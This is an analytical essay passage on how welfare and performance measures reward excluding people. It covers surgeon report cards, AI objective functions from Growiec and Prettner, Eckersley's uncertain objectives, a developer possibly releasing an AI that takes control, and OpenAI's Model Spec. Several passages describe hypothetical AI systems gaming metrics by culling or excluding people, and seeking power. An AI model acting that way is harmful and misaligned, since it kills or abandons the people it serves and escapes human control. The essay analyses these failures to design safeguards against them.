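In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of patients who had heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and later added figures for each surgeon. Pennsylvania published similar report cards from 1992. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 90 have a 2% chance of dying in surgery and 10 have a 20% chance. The expected death rate is 3.8%, but the surgeon can lower it to 2% by refusing the ten sickest patients. If those ten have a 40% chance of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 5.8.

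Both states adjusted the published rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in the records. A surgeon who fears bad publicity may also turn away a risky patient even when the adjustment is right on average.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends among elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. It judged how ill patients were from the time they had spent in hospital, and the cost of their hospital care, in the year before treatment. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.74% to 5.30% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away, showed no such change. Surgeons therefore seem to have chosen healthier patients for bypasses. In an earlier survey cited in the paper,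 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

Heart attack patients in the two states also became more likely to have bypass surgery, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%. All of the extra operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among patients who had been, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, as they clearly increased among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

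The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but looked only at patients who received surgery. Dranove and colleagues corrected for this by following everyone who had a heart attack, including patients surgeons might have refused. The lifetime average makes a similar correction by still counting people after they die.

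### Three objectives for a very powerful AI

Schools and surgeons can remove only a few people from their averages. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and makes society's main decisions without human interference. They describe three objectives it might maximise, named after Bentham, Mill and Rawls.

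Benthamite: N₀ ∫ e^((n−ρ)t) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

Millian: ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

Rawlsian: ∫ e^(−ρt) u(min{c₁(t), …, c_N(t)}) M(t) dt

Here C(t) is humanity's total consumption at time t, c₁ to c_N are each person's consumption, and u gives welfare as a function of consumption. N₀ is the starting population, n is its growth rate, and ρ is the rate at which the AI discounts the future. M(t) is the probability that humanity survives until time t. Under all three objectives, the AI divides output between consumption and investment in more machines.

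Growiec and Prettner conclude that the Benthamite AI would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. The Millian AI would prefer a small population, which they say could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". The Rawlsian AI would redistribute consumption until everybody had the same amount.

These conclusions about population size don't follow from the formulas as written, because the first two use total consumption where one would expect consumption per head. Suppose machines on the island produce 1,000 units a year and welfare is the natural logarithm of consumption. The Millian score each year is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whether one person or a million people share the goods. An AI maximising that score would have no reason either to kill anyone or to keep more than one person alive. The Benthamite formula multiplies this score by the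 number of people, so the result rises with every newcomer, however little each person gets.

With consumption per head, C/N, the results match those of the earlier manna case, where goods arrive without work. The Millian AI would aim for a single survivor. The Benthamite AI would aim for about 368 people consuming 2.7 units each, and would use any growth in output to add more people at that level of consumption. That is a disappointing use of enormous wealth, though these lives would be somewhat better than barely worth living.

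On the island where people worked, the averager stopped at 100 because a smaller workforce would have left less for each person. Automation removes that protection. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people's mental work limits output until machines can do all of it, after which output depends almost entirely on machines. Killing someone then causes little or no loss of output for the survivors.

The Rawlsian AI is also dangerous if its list includes only living people. Suppose five islanders consume 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. Sharing equally raises the lowest amount from 2 to 6, but killing four islanders and giving everything to the fifth raises it to 30. If the dead stay on the list with a consumption of zero, a single killing reduces the score to zero, the lowest possible.

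Growiec and Prettner also combine the three objectives in a general formula, which multiplies the welfare term by N^ν and replaces total consumption with

(c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ)

They intend ν to set how much population size matters and μ to set how much inequality matters, but μ also affects the preferred population size. Suppose ν is zero and N people share 1,000 units equally. If μ is 1/2, the expression equals 1,000N, so doubling the population doubles it. If μ is −1, the expression equals 1,000/N², so doubling the population reduces it by three-quarters. A designer who adjusted μ only to make the AI give more weight to equality could therefore also make it favour a smaller population instead of a larger one. Dividing the sum by N before taking the root would avoid this, because the expression would then equal consumption per head whenever everyone had the same amount.

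Growiec and Prettner describe the Millian case as Grill's time-indexed average, but Grill counts each life once, in the year it begins, so an early death cannot raise the score. With consumption per head, Growiec and Prettner's formula would be a momentary average, which an early death can raise. The survival probability M(t) doesn't prevent this, because it penalises human extinction but not the killing of most people.

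They acknowledge that nobody knows the right form of the welfare function or whether it should depend on total consumption. Their main finding is that society should spend far more on making AI safe. These problems don't undermine that finding, because the calculations behind it assume that the AI cannot change population growth. These problems would matter a great deal to an engineer who used one of the formulas as an AI system's goal.

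### Objectives that leave some questions open

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making important decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single objective function, however it is corrected. His examples include autonomous weapons, software that advises judges on prisoners, and programs that allocate doctors' time. Any complete ranking of outcomes is subject to the impossibility theorems of population ethics, whether engineers write it down or a machine learns it from human choices.

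Adding total and average welfare together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 8 billion people have an average welfare of 10, and we multiply the average by 8 billion so that it counts as much as the total. If technology later allows 8 trillion people at a welfare of 1, the average will contribute about a thousandth of the score, and the formula will be almost the same as the total view even though nobody chose that.

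Eckersley proposes two kinds of uncertain objective. The first is a partial ordering, which lets a system treat two outcomes as impossible to compare. Many people want to make four judgements about the populations used earlier: Drab is better than Crowd, Crowd is at least as good as Pinprick, Pinprick is better than Small, and Small is better than Drab. These judgements form a circle, so they can't all be right. If a system treats only Small and Drab as impossible to compare, the other three judgements still imply that Drab is better than Small. Eckersley proves that a system has to treat at least two of the pairs in any such circle as impossible to compare.

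The second kind of objective gives each judgement a probability. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgements. If a system spreads its confidence over many rankings, the probabilities that each judgement is contradicted therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 25% or more. In a circle of n judgements, at least one of these probabilities is 1/n or more. Further evidence cannot make the system nearly certain of all four judgements.

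Eckersley's proposal describes moral uncertainty better than a single score does, but it leaves open what the system should do when it is uncertain which option is best. He lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a better option, and says that none is ideal. On an island heading for 990 people, choosing to do nothing means letting the population reach that number. Choosing at random is risky when the choice comes up repeatedly. If a system gave a cull a 1% chance of being best and chose it with that probability each year, it would have a 63% chance of ordering at least one cull in 100 years. Eckersley would allow only options whose probability of being best is above some threshold, which could exclude the cull, but someone must set that threshold.

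A system that may choose freely between outcomes it can't compare can also end up with a clearly worse one. Suppose it treats two outcomes as incomparable whenever total and average welfare rank them differently. It could then move from 100 people with a welfare of 10 each to 200 people at 6, and later to 100 people at 9. Each move looks permissible, but the final outcome is worse than the first on both measures, and the second move may have involved killing 100 people. The system could avoid this by keeping a record of its starting point and rejecting any sequence of moves that ends somewhere worse.

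More seriously, uncertainty about which measure is right doesn't protect people when killing them scores higher on every measure being considered. On the island of 800 people, if we ignore fear and grief, killing 410 of them scores higher than leaving the population as it is on the momentary average, the lifetime average and the total. A system that was unsure which of the three to use would therefore still favour the killing.

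Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture. The first is easier to believe than the second, because energy, computing power and control are useful for almost any objective. An AI that didn't know what was best might still gather as much of them as it could.

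### The charge against utilitarian developers

The guest essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the moral views of the people who build AI are themselves a danger. According to the essay, many influential employees of AI companies hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, which gives human welfare no priority over an equal amount of AI welfare. If AI systems can feel, and can have more welfare than people from the same resources, this view seems to favour replacing the whole human species.

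Suppose the resources that support one person could support 1,000 digital minds, each with as much welfare as a person. Keeping 8 billion people alive would then use resources that could support 8 trillion such minds. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings with an exceptional capacity for welfare. They also describe a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%.

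According to the essay, perhaps none of the developers it discusses would endorse human extinction. Its greater concern is choices whose outcome no one can guarantee. For example, voters might decide to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian developer who thought this would sacrifice an enormous amount of future welfare might then release an AI able to take control, accepting some risk that humanity would die out.

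The evidence that many developers think this way is thin. The AI Frontiers essay relies partly on friendships, marriages and past links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. None of these shows what somebody would do in a crisis. The essay also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they think machines would be morally better than us. This is one person's estimate, and it covers the whole profession rather than the people who make the main decisions.

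A total utilitarian can also reply that caution follows from the theory. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and replacing humanity with machines that felt nothing would reduce all future welfare to zero. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a century to find out would use up about one ten-millionth of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a mistake by more than about one in ten million. This is a good argument against acting soon, but it gives a total utilitarian no reason to keep humans in charge once we know whether AI systems feel.

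The compromise of giving humanity 0.01% is also more generous than it sounds. Growiec and Prettner think a fully automated economy might eventually grow by 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, output would be a million times larger after about 62 years, and humanity's share would be 100 times the world's entire output today. The weakness of this reply is that humans would have to trust far more powerful beings to keep honouring the agreement.

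Switching to the average view would not help, since it can favour replacement too. The essay instead recommends Eigenism, a theory on which each person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. This would give humans good reason to protect humanity. But an AI that cared most about those closest to it might put its owners and regular users first, and a sick man without relatives could again have little protection. A ban on killing people or taking power from them without their consent would address the danger more directly, and a total utilitarian could accept it as a side constraint.

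### How OpenAI guides its models

OpenAI does not ask its models to maximise total or average welfare. Since October 2026, its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, has centred on five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

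The order of authority also differs from the island's. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It argued that if models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, OpenAI would have to settle moral questions at a very broad level.

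Under this approach, a model follows legitimate human instructions in cases where Eckersley's uncertain system would be undecided. The risk of a badly chosen welfare measure therefore comes mainly from the people who give the instructions. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to improve the average outcome of its heart operations. The agent could schedule better follow-up care, or it could quietly direct the sickest patients elsewhere. The second method would fit the literal request but conflict with what the hospital presumably wants and with the Spec's concern for everyone affected.

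Whether a model would recognise this depends on its training as well as on the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he calls solid. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples do little to show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Cases in which a measure improves because someone is no longer counted in it would be useful additions.

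### Choosing what to count and what to forbid

A designer can remove much of the incentive to exclude people by fixing the list of people to be counted before the system acts. A school's list would include every pupil enrolled at the start of the year, and a hospital's list would include every patient who arrived with a heart attack. In the earlier example of five islanders at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, killing the one at 2 raises the average of the living from 6 to 7. If she stays on the list at zero, the average falls to 5.6. Her death could raise the average only if the others gained more than 2 units between them.

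The designer also has to decide how to score people who are missing. A school that may leave absent pupils out of its results has a reason to suspend the weakest. If absent pupils count as zero, the school has a strong reason to bring everybody in, perhaps including children too ill to sit a test. For pupils with a good reason to be absent, an independent estimate based on earlier results would be fairer. Zero is the natural score for the further welfare of someone the system has killed.

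A system that measures only the welfare of a fixed list of people could leave everyone born later in misery without lowering its score. A designer could add a minimum standard of living for those born later, but the system might then meet it by preventing the births of people likely to fall below it. Reporting the number of births separately would help people see whether living standards had improved or only the population had changed.

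The length of time a measure covers also affects which policies look successful. Texas's yearly test results looked good, but the damage to exempted pupils' job prospects would show up only a decade or more later. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients for a year, long enough to see more readmissions but not to see whether surgeons eventually improved. Even 25 years can be too short to judge a population policy, since a strict birth limit looks best before its large working generation grows old. A designer can't wait a lifetime for every result, but can check early figures against later ones and avoid giving large rewards for the early figures alone.

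Whether a system may change the number of people is a separate decision. With a fixed population, total and average welfare rank policies in the same order, so designers can build an AI to manage hospitals or farms without taking a position on population ethics. They could score each policy using an independent population forecast and give the system no credit for making the population differ from it. But almost every large policy affects births to some extent, and an AI that gets no credit for these effects may ignore them. If a housing plan made family homes so expensive that births fell by 5%, people should hear about it and decide whether to accept the plan.

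None of these precautions rules out every killing, because on a crowded enough island a cull raises even the lifetime average. The system therefore also needs an absolute ban on killing, applied before it compares any scores. Subtracting a penalty for each death would be weaker. With 8 billion people, a gain of a tenth of a unit each adds up to 800 million units, so a penalty of a million units per death would still allow almost 800 killings. The ban should also cover withholding the food or medical care a person needs to live, as the case of the sick islander showed.

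Banning methods of exclusion one at a time is unlikely to work. In 2001 Texas prohibited most test exemptions for special-education pupils, but it also introduced an alternative test whose results didn't count towards a school's rating. Schools moved their weak pupils to that test, and Choi finds that the prohibition had no real effect on the schools' behaviour. Committees that included school staff had also decided which pupils to exempt. Someone other than the school, hospital or AI system being scored should therefore keep the list of people who count.
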